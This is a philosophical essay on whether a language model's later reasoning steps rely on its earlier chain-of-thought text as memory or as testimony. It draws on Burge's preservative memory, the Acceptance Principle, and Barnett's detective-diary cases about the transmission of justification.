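# How a language model's later steps rely on its earlier reasoning text, as memory or as testimony

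## What a later step receives, and two ways of relying on it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Each run of the network over the text so far, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that might come next. A simple procedure then draws one token according to those probabilities (sampling) and adds it to the end of the text, and another forward pass starts on the longer text. Chatbots write everything this way, including the reasoning text, or chain of thought, that many models now write before they answer, which improves their results on hard problems.

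Suppose a user asks a model for 17 × 24, and it writes "17 × 20 = 340", then "17 × 4 = 68", then "408". We call the whole sequence of forward passes a run. The pass that produces "408" is a later step, and the passes that produced "340" are earlier steps. The later step can add 68 to the written "340" without multiplying 17 by 20 again. If it does, it relies on what an earlier step wrote.

Philosophers have two well-developed explanations of why it can be reasonable to rely on an earlier conclusion. A person may have reached the conclusion before and kept it in memory, or may accept it on testimony, because somebody says so. It is not obvious which explanation, if either, fits a language model reading its own output.

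### What the last step has in front of it

Suppose, for simplicity, that each number is a single token. The input to the pass that writes "408" is then the user's question, any instructions the operator placed ahead of it, and every token of reasoning text up to that point. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as a recursion. If $S_0$ is the user's input and $M$ is the network together with the random draw, then

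$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k),$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the new token at the end. On their account nothing except the sequence $S_k$ persists from one cycle to the next. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds to what it was on entering. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. After enough intervals the board may read "17 × 20 = 340", and the person looking at it has no recollection of working that out.

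The whiteboard analogy leaves out the cache. As the network processes a token, each layer computes vectors called keys and values for that position. The key indicates what kind of information the position holds, and the value carries that information. The cache stores both. A later pass computes its own query vectors, compares them with the stored keys, and draws in the values whose keys match best. So the pass that writes "408" can use both the characters "340" and internal results from every earlier position, including the one just after "17 × 20 =", where the network was computing what to write next.

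In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens (8 heads, 80 layers, 100 earlier positions), each carrying a vector of 128 numbers (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). Some of the information these links carry resembles a plan. When Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the first word of the new line, and that feature steered the words that followed.

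These two descriptions are compatible. The cached vectors are the output of fixed weights applied to the tokens, so if an operator deletes the cache and gives the same network the same text, the network will rebuild the vectors almost exactly. Operators do this routinely when they move a conversation from one server to another. Levy and colleagues are therefore right that the network could recompute everything in the cache from the text, and Beckmann and Butlin are also right that far more passes between steps than a human reader would find in the transcript.

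The vectors cached for "17 × 20 = 340" would have been the same if a stranger had typed those tokens in the same place. So although the cache looks like a memory trace in its content, it could have come about the way any reader's understanding of a page does.

Some systems are exceptions to all of this. *Foundations of Large Language Models* describes a method called "chain of continuous thought", which feeds the output vector of the network's last layer directly back in as the next input, without converting it to a word. The later step has no sentence to read, so testimony is a much less natural comparison. Ordinary models, which pass on text, are harder to settle.

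### Justification, entitlement, defeat

Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold. Someone who guesses "408" and happens to be right has a true belief without justification. The familiar kind of justification consists of reasons the believer could give if asked. But people hold many beliefs they could give little reason for, such as that they ate breakfast this morning, and it seems harsh to call all of these unreasonable.

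An entitlement is a default right to rely on a source without first having evidence that it is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* likens it to the right to vote, which a citizen of the right age has without earning it or even knowing about it. The philosopher Tyler Burge reserves "justification" for reasons a thinker can reach by reflection and treats entitlement as a related but separate notion. Many others use "justification" for both, which is simpler here. Burge's list of sources on which people may rely by default includes both memory and the word of others, so saying that a later step is entitled to use "340" does not settle whether the step relies on it as memory or as testimony.

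An entitlement can lapse when there is a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. Some defeaters are evidence that the belief is false. *Epistemic Defeaters* gives the example of a person who believes that a bowl holds sugar until the coffee tastes of salt. Others weaken the support for the belief without showing that it is false. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a widget looks blue, and then it turns out that a blue light is shining on it. Both kinds can arise for "340". A calculator might show a different product, or a test might show that the model gets one multiplication in three wrong.

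### The two answers

On the memory answer, the run computed that 17 × 20 is 340 and still has that conclusion, so the later step needs no new reason to accept it. The whole calculation supports "408", including the steps already finished, and the text serves as storage. Any reasoning that takes time seems to need something like this, since nobody holds every step of a long argument in mind at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* explains that Burge thinks memory holds the support for past steps constant while later ones go forward. He calls this preservative memory, which keeps a conclusion available without adding to its justification.

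On the testimony answer, the later step treats "17 × 20 = 340" as a statement and accepts it because it is in the text. The support for "408" then includes the trustworthiness of the source, roughly that lines like this one, from a writer like this one, tend to be true. Some philosophers have wanted to explain human memory the same way, as if remembering were reading one's old diary. Barnett (2015), in *Is memory merely testimony from one's former self?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that memory and a diary play different psychological roles. The testimony answer at least has a stronger starting point for a language model than for people, because there really is a text and the later step takes it as input.

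The memory and testimony views can differ over whether a poorly supported earlier step undermines a later one. Suppose the network gave "340" a probability barely higher than that of "330" or "350", and happened to draw the right number. The final answer, "408", is correct, but the views can disagree about whether it is justified. If memory only preserves justification, "408" is no better supported than the near-guess on which it rests ("garbage in, garbage out"). On the testimony view, "408" could be justified even though "340" was not, because someone with good grounds for trusting a speaker can reasonably accept what the speaker, on this one occasion, merely guessed.

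The contrast between memory and testimony holds only roughly. Some philosophers hold that a person can be justified in keeping a remembered belief after forgetting the flaw in its origin. Longworth (2021), in *Preserving Reasons*, defends the view that a hearer can come to believe something for the speaker's own reasons. If so, testimony presumably passes on bad reasons too.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly imagines two people who finish a long piece of reasoning in exactly the same mental state, though one of them made a serious mistake on the way. They are equally justified if only their present state matters, but may not be if history matters too. A network cannot produce quite this pair by itself, because the same text always produces the same computation, including the probability assigned to "340". But the sampler may have drawn that token, or a person or another network may have inserted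 it. For a model, then, the dispute about history narrows to whether the token's origin matters when everything computed from it is identical.

The need for evidence of reliability is also more disputed for testimony than for memory. Few philosophers ask people to check their memory's track record before using it, partly because checking would itself require memory. On testimony, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes reductionists, who hold that a hearer's justification for believing a speaker must come from other sources, such as perception and induction, from anti-reductionists, who hold that testimony is itself a source of justification. If the reductionists are right and later steps rely on earlier text as testimony, "408" is unjustified unless something in the system amounts to evidence that its arithmetic lines are usually true.

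It is hard to say what would justify a later step in relying on earlier reasoning text. Training might have left the network disposed to rely on earlier lines about as much as they deserve, and perhaps that would be enough. The model's confidence at individual steps seems a poor substitute. Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought* that early errors carry forward through a chain, so a model can appear certain at each step and still be unreliable over the whole chain.

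Finally, the two answers differ on what counts as a reason to stop relying on earlier text. Suppose the model's reasoning text contains the line "17 × 20 = 340". On either answer, a calculator that shows a different product is a reason to stop relying on it. But suppose it turns out that a user typed the line. On the testimony answer, the speaker has changed, and the line may well remain acceptable if the user is honest and can multiply. On the memory answer, the later step has lost its ground for relying on the line, however good the user is at arithmetic, because the run never reached that conclusion and so had nothing to preserve.

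### Whose conclusion was it?

Memory, as people ordinarily think of it, belongs to one thinker. So it matters what the thinker is here, and there are several candidates.

The smallest candidate for the reasoner is a single forward pass. It lasts for one token, so if it is the reasoner, all the text it receives comes from other reasoners. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds a view close to this. As Beckmann and Butlin report his argument, only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step to the next, which is too little to sustain a lasting subject. They reply that the cache provides much richer connections between steps.

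Beckmann and Butlin favour something larger, the model as it runs on one conversation, though they treat certain character-based views as serious rivals. A run here means a stretch of such a conversation, so on their view "340" is the reasoner's own earlier result. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the entity to the thread of the conversation, so it can survive a change of model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the replacement network has to build a new cache with different weights and may not recreate the old plans. If the operator swapped models just after "340", the same reasoner would carry on under the thread view, whereas Beckmann and Butlin would say that a new one starts by reading its predecessor's arithmetic.

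One could also pick the model, meaning the weights. But the weights are the same in every conversation, so a line the model wrote for a different user last week would be as much its own as the line it has just written, which is a strange sort of memory. Or one could pick the character the model presents, such as a helpful assistant with stable traits. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) treats such characters as only potential minds until a conversation brings them out. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) distinguishes six ways of framing an AI self, including the weights, the instance and the character, and there is no agreement on which is right.

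Settling this would not settle the main question, because a person still has to read their old diary even though they wrote it.

### Asking without assuming beliefs

This vocabulary was made for creatures that have beliefs, and whether language models have them is disputed. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what these networks compute. Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to them. We can ask how later steps rely on earlier text without settling this dispute. Here, a system treats "340" as true if it uses the number as one would use a true statement. For example, it writes "408" when the earlier text contains "340", and "418" when that number is replaced with "350". This is a fact about behaviour that anyone can test. One can then ask what would justify a system in relying on the number this way, as one would ask of a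 person.

The test is needed because a later step could depend on "340" without treating it as true. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that writes every intermediate number ten too high and subtracts ten when it reads the number back. The program could still use its notes, even though the numbers in them would be false. A model's text might in principle work the same way.

No published work appears to address whether a later step relies on reasoning text as memory or as testimony, though some work is related. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, applies two conditions from the epistemology of testimony, reference and causation, to models' statements about their own minds, and finds that reports from models before their later training fail the reference condition. In that work, however, the model is speaking to a human audience. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026)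 borrows a task from the psychology of memory in which a model either completes a word pair or receives the finished pair, then judges whether the second word came from itself or from outside. This tests whether a model can tell its own words from another's, which is relevant to defeaters but reveals little about what would justify using either.

*Memory in the Loop* (2026) uses speed of access as the test for when an external store becomes part of an agent's working memory. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner considers language models as the inner speech of a larger system, in the role that talking to oneself has for a child learning to tie a shoe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the epistemology of memory has been about human memory, so applying its arguments to a network goes beyond what they were meant to show.

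## A mathematician's long proof and preservative memory

Some proofs are too long to hold in mind at once. A mathematician may prove a lemma (a minor result needed for a larger one) in the morning and use it in the afternoon, when she can no longer say how its proof went. Most people would still say that she has proved the theorem. Burge introduced the idea of preservative memory for cases like hers. Her use of the lemma resembles a run in which a later step adds 68 to "340" without repeating the multiplication.

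*Content Preservation* (Burge, 1993) begins with Descartes, who noticed that in a long deduction we can know that the last link connects with the first without taking in all the links between them at once. We only remember having gone through them. Descartes still counted the result as certain knowledge, though he thought long deductions more open to error than what we see at a glance. This is plausible, since every link adds a small risk. Burge thinks the result can also be a priori.

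For Burge, a belief is justified a priori if sense experience contributes nothing to the force of its justification. This does not require certainty. A person can be justified a priori in believing a false answer to a hard sum, and observation can defeat that justification, for instance by showing that the person was drunk at the time. The term matters here mainly as a test of what memory contributes. If memory added a premise about the past to the mathematician's proof, her justification for believing the theorem would rest partly on experience and would not be a priori.

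### Using memory without reasoning about it

Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher known for his work on the theory of knowledge, thought that someone who relies on memory partway through a proof uses an extra premise, that she remembers having established the earlier step. This premise is a contingent fact about her own past, so on his view she may know the theorem by proof in a loose sense, but not strictly a priori.

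Burge replies that relying on memory is different from reasoning about it. In the passages that Christensen and Kornblith (1997) quote in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, he says that memory supplies the lemma itself to the proof, and no propositions about memory, the reasoner or past events. If the possibility of forgetting were enough to add a premise about memory, all reasoning would include such premises, because, as he puts it, "Any reasoning in time must use memory."

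Writing the missing premise into the proof would only create the need for another. Suppose the mathematician adds the line "I remember proving the lemma, and my memory is usually right". Using that line also takes time, so by Chisholm's standard she now needs another line saying that she remembers the first one. At some point she has to continue without adding another such line. The same is true of a model. It could write "I worked out 340 above and my arithmetic is usually right" before adding 68, but a later step would then have to rely on that sentence too.

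Burge allows that people sometimes reason about their memories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* lists three kinds of memory in his work. Experiential memory is from one's own point of view, such as remembering blowing out the candles at one's fourteenth birthday party. Memory for a fact includes remembering that the United States tried many times to kill Fidel Castro. Purely preservative memory, for example, keeps a lemma available during a proof.

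Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes his definition of a purely preservative process, which "introduces no subject matter, constitutes no element in a justification, and adds no force". A recalled belief therefore has whatever justification it had when it entered memory. If the mathematician proved her lemma in the morning, she is still justified a priori in believing it in the afternoon. If she had reached it by measuring triangles with a ruler, her justification would still be empirical. But if she misremembers the lemma, the morning's proof does not support the theorem.

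### Does human memory preserve anything?

Christensen and Kornblith doubt that memory's role could be this modest. They imagine Annie, who believes Pythagoras's theorem but has forgotten how she learned it. Perhaps she saw a proof, or took a fellow student's word for it after considering whether he was lying. If her belief isn't justified a priori, even supposing she once did the proof, then relying on memory does prevent a belief from being justified a priori. If it is justified a priori however she learned it, then so are most of our beliefs about the world, such as that George Washington was president, since we hold them in the same way. And if the answer depends on how she learned it, two people with all the same present beliefs, reasons and abilities could differ in whether their belief is justified a priori because of something that happened twenty years ago.

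Burge takes the last option. His *Interlocution, perception, and memory* (1997) responds directly to Christensen and Kornblith's paper. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, cites that reply for the view that preservative memory is neutral, so the original source of a belief settles what kind of justification survives. Christensen and Kornblith admit that their argument against him is not decisive, because a philosopher who already thinks that history matters to justification will not object to the result. The same choice came up with Kelly's pair of reasoners. Burge's view implies that two runs with identical text can differ in how well supported "408" is.

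Their other objection comes from psychology. Burge's account suggests that memory works like a hall of records, where beliefs stay unchanged between storage and retrieval. But psychologists find that people reconstruct what they remember, drawing on their other beliefs when they encode, store and retrieve it. To show that this matters for justification, Christensen and Kornblith describe two people who believe that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Both had good reasons at first but have forgotten them. Sophie retains the belief because it fits with what she learned in an excellent course on the Vikings. Sam retains it because it fits with a crackpot's book, which also says that the Vikings invented the light bulb. The book makes no claim about Columbus, but Sam would have forgotten the matter without it. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and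 Sam's is not.

If Christensen and Kornblith are right about Sam, memory can keep a belief but lose its justification, even when nothing has turned up against the belief. One could answer that the crackpot's book explains why Sam still has the belief but has no bearing on its support, as a good night's sleep might explain why someone remembers a lemma. I doubt that the example alone can settle this. In any case, it concerns beliefs that people keep for years, whereas the mathematician needs her lemma for an afternoon. Christensen and Kornblith also say that they have not shown a priori reasoning over time to be impossible.

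Philosophers still disagree about whether memory preserves justification and content. Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, calls the view that memory preserves justification an unchallenged orthodoxy (though the Sam case looks like a challenge from twenty years earlier) and raises three dilemmas for it, partly from cognitive psychology. Mohan Matthen, in *Is Memory Preservation?*, accepts Burge's point that we can use what we remember without a premise about memory's reliability, but questions whether memory simply preserves content. *(In defence of) preservationism and the previous awareness condition* separates theories of the process of remembering from theories of successful remembering, and argues that objections to preservationism conflate the two. Some philosophers who think that memory does preserve content suggest that a later thought refers back to an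 earlier one, much as a pronoun refers back to a name. Speech between two people may not work that way, which would limit any comparison between memory and testimony.

A language model's text preserves what was written more reliably than any human memory. The token "340" does not fade or drift towards what the model would predict, and the tenth pass to read it gets the same token as the first. But how a pass uses the token depends on the weights and on all the text before it. So the psychologists' objection has little force against the storage of "340", but more against its retrieval.

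### From intelligible words to a right to believe them

Burge's Acceptance Principle holds that a person is entitled to accept something that is presented as true and that they can understand, unless they have stronger reasons not to. The principle applies beyond proofs, for example when a stranger tells you where she grew up. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the argument for it, which starts from the fact that a statement makes sense.

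Burge argues that only a source that forms beliefs and intentions for reasons can express a proposition. An intelligible statement is therefore a fallible sign of a rational source. A rational source has abilities such as perception, memory and inference, which mostly give it true beliefs in normal conditions, and it corrects some of its mistakes. It usually doesn't make assertions about matters it isn't competent to judge. So an intelligible statement is also a fallible sign of truth, and people who accept such statements will mostly form true beliefs in normal conditions. For Burge, an entitlement consists in using an ability that is working normally and is reliable in normal conditions, so the hearer has the entitlement without having to know this argument.

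The obvious difficulty is that rational people lie. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth, whatever the reasoner's personal interests. A liar may be acting sensibly all things considered, but goes against that function, and without special grounds for suspicion we may presume that a speaker isn't doing so. Graham grants that reason has the function of giving the reasoner true beliefs, whatever the reasoner would like to be true, but he objects that asserting something to someone else is an action, and practical interests properly govern actions. He also points out that a thing can have a function and seldom fulfil it, as almost no sperm fertilise an egg. And since people often report what they have seen, the argument works only if perception is necessarily reliable, a claim Burge had given up by 2003.

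For a language model, the weak point is the inference from intelligibility to a rational source. When Burge wrote in 1993, fluent statements about new subjects came almost entirely from people. "17 × 20 = 340" is intelligible, but whether the network that wrote it is a rational source is part of the dispute. One could trace its intelligibility to the people who wrote the training text, who were rational, but they did not do this calculation for this user, so their rationality supports the number only indirectly. Graham's worry about lying seems less pressing, since there is no obvious motive for making an earlier step mislead a later one.

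In a 1998 essay on computer proofs, Burge extended his account of accepting the word of others to mathematics done with a computer's help. The essay applies most directly to a user who reads "408" on the screen, who is in much the same position as a mathematician reading a computer's output. Its implications for the steps inside the machine are less clear. An ordinary program that stores 340 in a register and later adds 68 to it looks like a very pure case of preservation, if a program has any justification to preserve. A language model's reasoning text falls somewhere between a number stored in a register and output read by a user.

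### What a hearer gets besides the speaker's reasons

In 1993 Burge closely compared interlocution, his term for learning from what others say, with preservative memory. Hearing words carries a proposition from one mind to another, just as memory carries it from one time to another. Graham (2018) gives the example of Sally, who knows a priori that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick, who has no other grounds for believing it. On Burge's early view, Rick then knows it a priori too, although he has done no mathematics and relied on hearing Sally. Burge thought most of us once knew Pythagoras's theorem in this way.

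But the comparison was never exact, because Rick's belief has a kind of support that preservative memory doesn't provide. Besides Sally's proof, he has an entitlement of his own, which comes from the general reliability of understanding and accepting what people say. Malmgren (2013) argues in *A Priori Testimony Revisited* that Rick would have this entitlement if Sally had no justification for what she said, and even if he had vividly hallucinated her saying it. He could not *know* that the number is prime in those cases, but he would have some justification for believing it.

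Philosophers disagree about whether testimony can both generate and preserve justification. According to Graham, Albert Casullo thinks it can only generate justification and Sanford Goldberg thinks it can only preserve it. If Casullo is right, the analogy with memory fails. Barnett objects to the idea that a speaker's reasons reach the hearer at all.

### The fact that somebody said it

Critics focused on the claim that Rick's justification could be a priori, since he had to hear Sally first and hearing is a form of perception. Burge answered that perception can make understanding possible without supporting the resulting belief. For example, a student may need a diagram to follow a proof in geometry, but only the proof supports the theorem.

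Christensen and Kornblith have a good test for this. If the student discovers that she hallucinated the diagram, her proof is still as good as it was. But if Mary tells Ben there is a stop sign on the corner, and Ben then learns that he hallucinated Mary, he loses his reason to believe the sign is there. Ben needed someone to have asserted the sentence, as well as to understand it himself.

Malmgren's 2006 paper makes a similar point. She takes Burge to assume that a perception can support a belief only if the two represent the same things, or if the thinker could retrace the steps between them. Her counterexample is a professor's three-year-old daughter who sees a light on in his office. The daughter can be justified in believing that he is in, though she sees only the light and could not reconstruct the inference. Graham replies that Burge never stated this assumption and relied instead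 on several considerations that together made his view plausible. That seems a fair reading of Burge, but it does not remove the difficulty about Ben.

Burge later conceded, in a postscript to *Content Preservation*, that he had overestimated the analogy between testimony and memory. He accepted that the empirical fact that someone uttered the words always contributes something to the hearer's justification. Begby describes the postscript in a review of *Cognition through Understanding*, the 2013 collection of Burge's essays, and finds it odd that Burge presented the point as new when Malmgren had explored it in detail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, says that none of Burge's critics had identified the problem that changed his mind. The concession is about speech. Burge did not withdraw his account of memory in proofs, and Malmgren also thinks that her argument does not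 affect it.

A large network can probably multiply 17 by 20 in a single pass. If a later pass does this when it reads "17 × 20 = 340", the text works like the diagram, and it would not matter if the line had got there by accident. The network probably could not multiply two six-digit numbers in a single pass, so a later pass that read their product would depend on some earlier computation having produced the line, as Ben depends on Mary.

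### A reasoner who lasts

In "Memory and Persons" (2003) Burge argues that preservative memory is a condition of having a mind that represents the world at all. The encyclopedia's account gives three reasons. To carry out an intention, a creature has to keep track of it as its own, because someone else doing the same thing would not fulfil it. To perceive, it has to connect what it perceives from moment to moment with its own standpoint. To reason, it has to retain earlier steps as steps it took itself. Otherwise, Burge thinks, it would have to acquire the justification for a step again each time it relied on that step, and reasoning over time would be impossible.

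This adds a requirement that was only implicit in the proof example. The lemma must still be available to the mathematician in the afternoon, and she must also have it as *her* result, though she need not think about herself while using it. Burge uses this point against philosophers who hoped to explain what makes someone the same person over time through "quasi-memory", a state just like memory except that it need not come from one's own past. He argues that only a creature with a mind could have quasi-memories, and that having a mind already involves real memory and so a self that persists.

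Chat systems mark which parts of a conversation belong to the user's turn and which to the model's, and networks learn to treat the two differently. These markers could partly serve as a mark of ownership, but they record only whose turn the text is in, and an operator can put text in the model's turn that the model never produced. Burge's mark seems to require that the step really was the reasoner's own. If Burge is right, a run that reasons over time must have preservative memory somewhere, but it may not be in the written text.

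### Does the later step read "340" or just use it?

How directly the later step gets the number may not settle whether it relies on the earlier text as memory or as testimony. Simply having 340 available and adding 68 sounds like memory, while having to work out what a sentence means first sounds like testimony.

Burge's account of understanding makes this less helpful than it looks. He distinguishes comprehension, which is fast, automatic and involves no inference by the thinker, from interpretation, in which the hearer uses knowledge of the context to work out what a speaker means. "Seven is a prime number" needs only comprehension, while "That is brand new", said while pointing at a cluttered desk, also needs interpretation. Anne Bezuidenhout and others think that nearly all speech needs a good deal of interpretation, which would make it a poor example of pure preservation. But "17 × 20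 = 340" depends on context about as little as a sentence can. If the model had written "so that makes 340", a later pass would have to work out from the surrounding text what "that" referred to. Even so, a plain statement can still be testimony when the hearer understands it without consciously working anything out.

A network has no eyes or ears, but that does not make the "340" it takes in a memory either. Burge imagined creatures whose assertions go straight into one another's minds, with no sounds or marks to perceive. He thought they could still understand one another and learn from what they were told. A forward pass, which takes in tokens as numbers, resembles these creatures more than it resembles a person reading a page. But the creatures are still communicating, so information can arrive directly without being a memory.

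The text still differs from a register. A program that adds the contents of two registers does not have to identify 340 as the product of 17 and 20, because the programmer has already fixed what each register is for. A later pass has to pick out the right number from a text that also contains 17, 20, 24, 4 and 68, and it could pick the wrong one. To that extent it has to understand what it reads, and it gets the number more like a hearer does than like the mathematician does. Whether it is *merely* a hearer depends on whether the same reasoner did the multiplication, and we can't tell that from how it gets the number.

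Burge grants a default entitlement whether the earlier line is memory or testimony, so the later step need not check the line before using it. The general reliability of such lines adds support only if the line is testimony, and for Burge what counts is their reliability in the conditions that formed the ability to understand and accept them. For a network, those would presumably be the conditions of its training. If the line is memory, then, judging how well supported "408" is would require examining how the network arrived at "340" on this occasion and whether the result reached the later step intact. If it is testimony, one would also need to know how often lines of this kind were true in the text on which the network learned to rely on them.

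## A detective's diary, and remembering compared with reading

Burge held that memory keeps a conclusion's original support, and for some years he thought something similar happens when one person tells another the conclusion. Barnett agrees with him about memory but not about testimony. He starts with a detective who studies his clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. The detective later reports this to the chief of police without going over the clues again in his mind, and the chief believes him.

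Whether the detective is justified seems to depend on whether the clues really point to Plum. They were his reasons when he reached the conclusion, and they still are unless he has changed his mind. The chief doesn't know the clues, so his justification seems to depend on the fact that the detective named Plum and on whatever the chief knows about the detective's reliability.

In the sequel, years later, the detective has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion. He finds his old diary and reads that Plum did it. This resembles remembering because the conclusion was originally his, but he is learning it from a page and knows no more about the clues than the chief did. Barnett thinks this puts him in the chief's position.

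A later step that reads "340" in the model's earlier reasoning text seems, at first, much like the detective reading his diary. Whether the comparison holds depends on what separates a diary from a memory.

### Four views and three cases

Barnett defends what he calls the naive theory of testimony. On this theory, a hearer first learns only that a speaker has said something. She is justified in believing it if, from her own standpoint, the fact that the speaker said it is a good reason to think it true. She doesn't need to have checked the speaker's record, because the theory allows that she may be entitled by default to think that speakers are sincere and reliable. Her justification can't depend on facts she has no inkling of, such as whether this speaker really had good grounds.

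On the transmission view, which Barnett calls transmissivism, those grounds do matter. The speaker's reasons can justify a hearer's belief even if the hearer has no reasons of her own and doesn't know what the speaker's reasons are. Barnett attributes this view to David Owens and Frederick Schmitt and, with some hesitation, to Burge.

There is a similar pair of views about memory. According to preservativism, a remembered belief keeps whatever justification it was formed with, good or bad. According to the diary model, remembering gives a person evidence of what they once thought. On this model, when the detective recalls that it was Plum, he first notices that he seems to remember this. He then needs some justification for thinking that his memory accurately records his old judgements and that those judgements were usually right.

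Many philosophers think that evidence stops counting once a person has forgotten it. The diary model goes further. It implies that even clues the detective could recall right now count for nothing until he recalls them, just like clues on unread pages of his diary.

Barnett compares these views using three cases, each with one well-founded claim and one badly founded claim that have nothing to do with each other:

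- **Two Sources.** Sherlock makes a claim for good reasons and Clouseau makes another for bad reasons. The hearer has no evidence that favours either man, and she believes both.
- **Two Beliefs.** Someone reaches one conclusion on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad reasons. On Wednesday he recalls both conclusions without thinking about the reasons, though he has forgotten nothing.
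- **Two Entries.** Someone once wrote two conclusions in a diary, along with a good reason for one and a bad reason for the other. She has since forgotten all of it. Today she reads the conclusions but not the reasons, and believes both.

In the table, "equal" means the two beliefs are either both justified or both unjustified. A dash means the view does not cover the case.

| View | Two Sources | Two Beliefs | Two Entries |
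|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission view | unequal | – | unequal, if a diary counts as testimony |
| Naive theory of testimony | equal | – | equal |
| Preservativism | – | unequal | – |
| Diary model | – | equal | – |

Barnett accepts both the naive theory and preservativism, so he has to explain why the difference between good and bad reasons matters on Wednesday to the person who had them, but never matters to someone who only hears the conclusions.

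### The argument against the transmission view

For Barnett, to call a belief justified is partly to recommend holding it. Write $p$ for Sherlock's claim and $q$ for Clouseau's, $B$ for believing, $W$ for withholding belief and $O$ for what the hearer ought to do. The transmission view then implies that she ought to believe Sherlock and ought not to believe Clouseau:

$$O(Bp) \wedge O(\neg Bq)$$

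Anyone who considers a claim either believes it or withholds belief, if withholding covers every attitude short of belief. So if the hearer ought not to believe Clouseau, she ought to withhold:

$$O(\neg Bq) \rightarrow O(Wq)$$

But she is aware of nothing that favours Sherlock. It would be flagrantly irrational for her to believe him and withhold belief from Clouseau, and she ought not to be flagrantly irrational:

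$$O\,\neg(Bp \wedge Wq)$$

If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both. The transmission view therefore implies $O(Bp \wedge Wq)$, an obligation to combine two things that she ought not to combine. Nobody can be obliged both to do something and not to do it, so the transmission view must be wrong about this case.

Some philosophers think that justification permits beliefs but never requires them. On their view, Barnett needs another way to get from "she may not believe Clouseau" to "she may withhold". He relies on what he calls the Existence thesis, that given a person's total evidence, she is always in a position to take at least one justified attitude to any proposition. The thesis excludes only situations in which every possible attitude would be unjustified, which he calls epistemic quagmires. He counts someone as in a position to hold a justified belief even if she has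 taken a drug that stops her from seeing what her evidence plainly implies, and so can't form the belief, because the evidence is still available to her.

Unlike obligations, permissions to do two things separately don't always combine into permission to do both. If the weather reports are ambiguous, a person might be free to believe that it will rain and free to doubt that it will be cloudy, but not free to do both at once. Barnett thinks this won't help a defender of the transmission view, because on that view withholding belief is the hearer's *only* justified response to Clouseau. It would be strange if responding that way took away her right to believe Sherlock.

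The more serious reply comes from externalists, who think that justification can depend on facts outside the believer's perspective. They can say that a person's belief may be justified without being rational from her perspective. Sherlock's claim is supported by good reasons and Clouseau's isn't, whether or not she can tell.

Barnett answers that even committed externalists don't usually go this far. They accept that a hearer with strong evidence against a speaker's reliability isn't justified in believing him, even if he is reliable. This exception is meant to avoid endorsing beliefs that are irrational from the believer's own perspective, and it seems arbitrary to apply it to single beliefs but not to pairs. The externalist reply also weakens the case for the transmission view. Much of that view's appeal came from the analogy with memory, but one can accept preservativism about memory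 without separating justification from rationality.

He is more cautious in a later paper, *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*. He allows that externalists can resist if they reject one of three assumptions: that a justified attitude must be one a person could hold blamelessly, that some attitude is always permissible, and that a permissible attitude is always one a person could hold justifiably.

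Barnett argues against giving up the assumption about blame by describing Willie, who hears from a crank that it will rain and from a real expert that it won't. Both look like experts to Willie. The crank's word seems to prevent him from knowing that it will stay dry, which is hard to explain if he could blamelessly ignore it. The assumption linking permission to justification looks easier to drop. A shopper may be free to buy a pair of sneakers or leave them, though neither choice would be courageous or witty. Perhaps justification is a merit like courage or wit, and sometimes no available attitude has it.

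Longworth avoids the argument in another way. The argument assumes that the hearer lacks Sherlock's reasons, but perhaps she gains one of them by accepting what he says. The reason might simply be the fact that $p$, which she now knows. She would then have a better reason of her own for one belief than for the other. However, she needs to decide whether to believe Sherlock before she has this reason, when the two men still look the same to her. Longworth replies that if every supporting reason had to be available in advance, each piece of knowledge would need an earlier one, without end. He concludes only that we should suspend judgement on whether reasons must be available in advance, and therefore on his own view.

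### Why memory escapes

On Wednesday, the person in Two Beliefs still has Tuesday's bad reasons. He can think about them again, see that they are bad and drop the conclusion, while keeping Monday's conclusion because its reasons are good. Since this would not be arbitrary, Barnett can say that Tuesday's belief is unjustified without leaving the person no reasonable way to revise his beliefs. The diary model now looks strange, because it implies that his reasons changed overnight although he learned nothing and forgot nothing.

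Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, also thinks that the past can bear directly on what it is rational to believe now, but he doubts that Two Beliefs shows this. He calls the person in the example Kim and supposes that Kim hardly ever reasons badly. A defender of something like the diary model might then seem forced to say that Kim's good record now supports Tuesday's conclusion. Weatherson suggests that the defender can avoid this by holding that having made a judgement gives Kim no further support while he still has the evidence he based it on. Kim still has the bad evidence behind Tuesday's conclusion, so his good record doesn't support it. The problem remains only for someone who counts nothing but conscious states as evidence.

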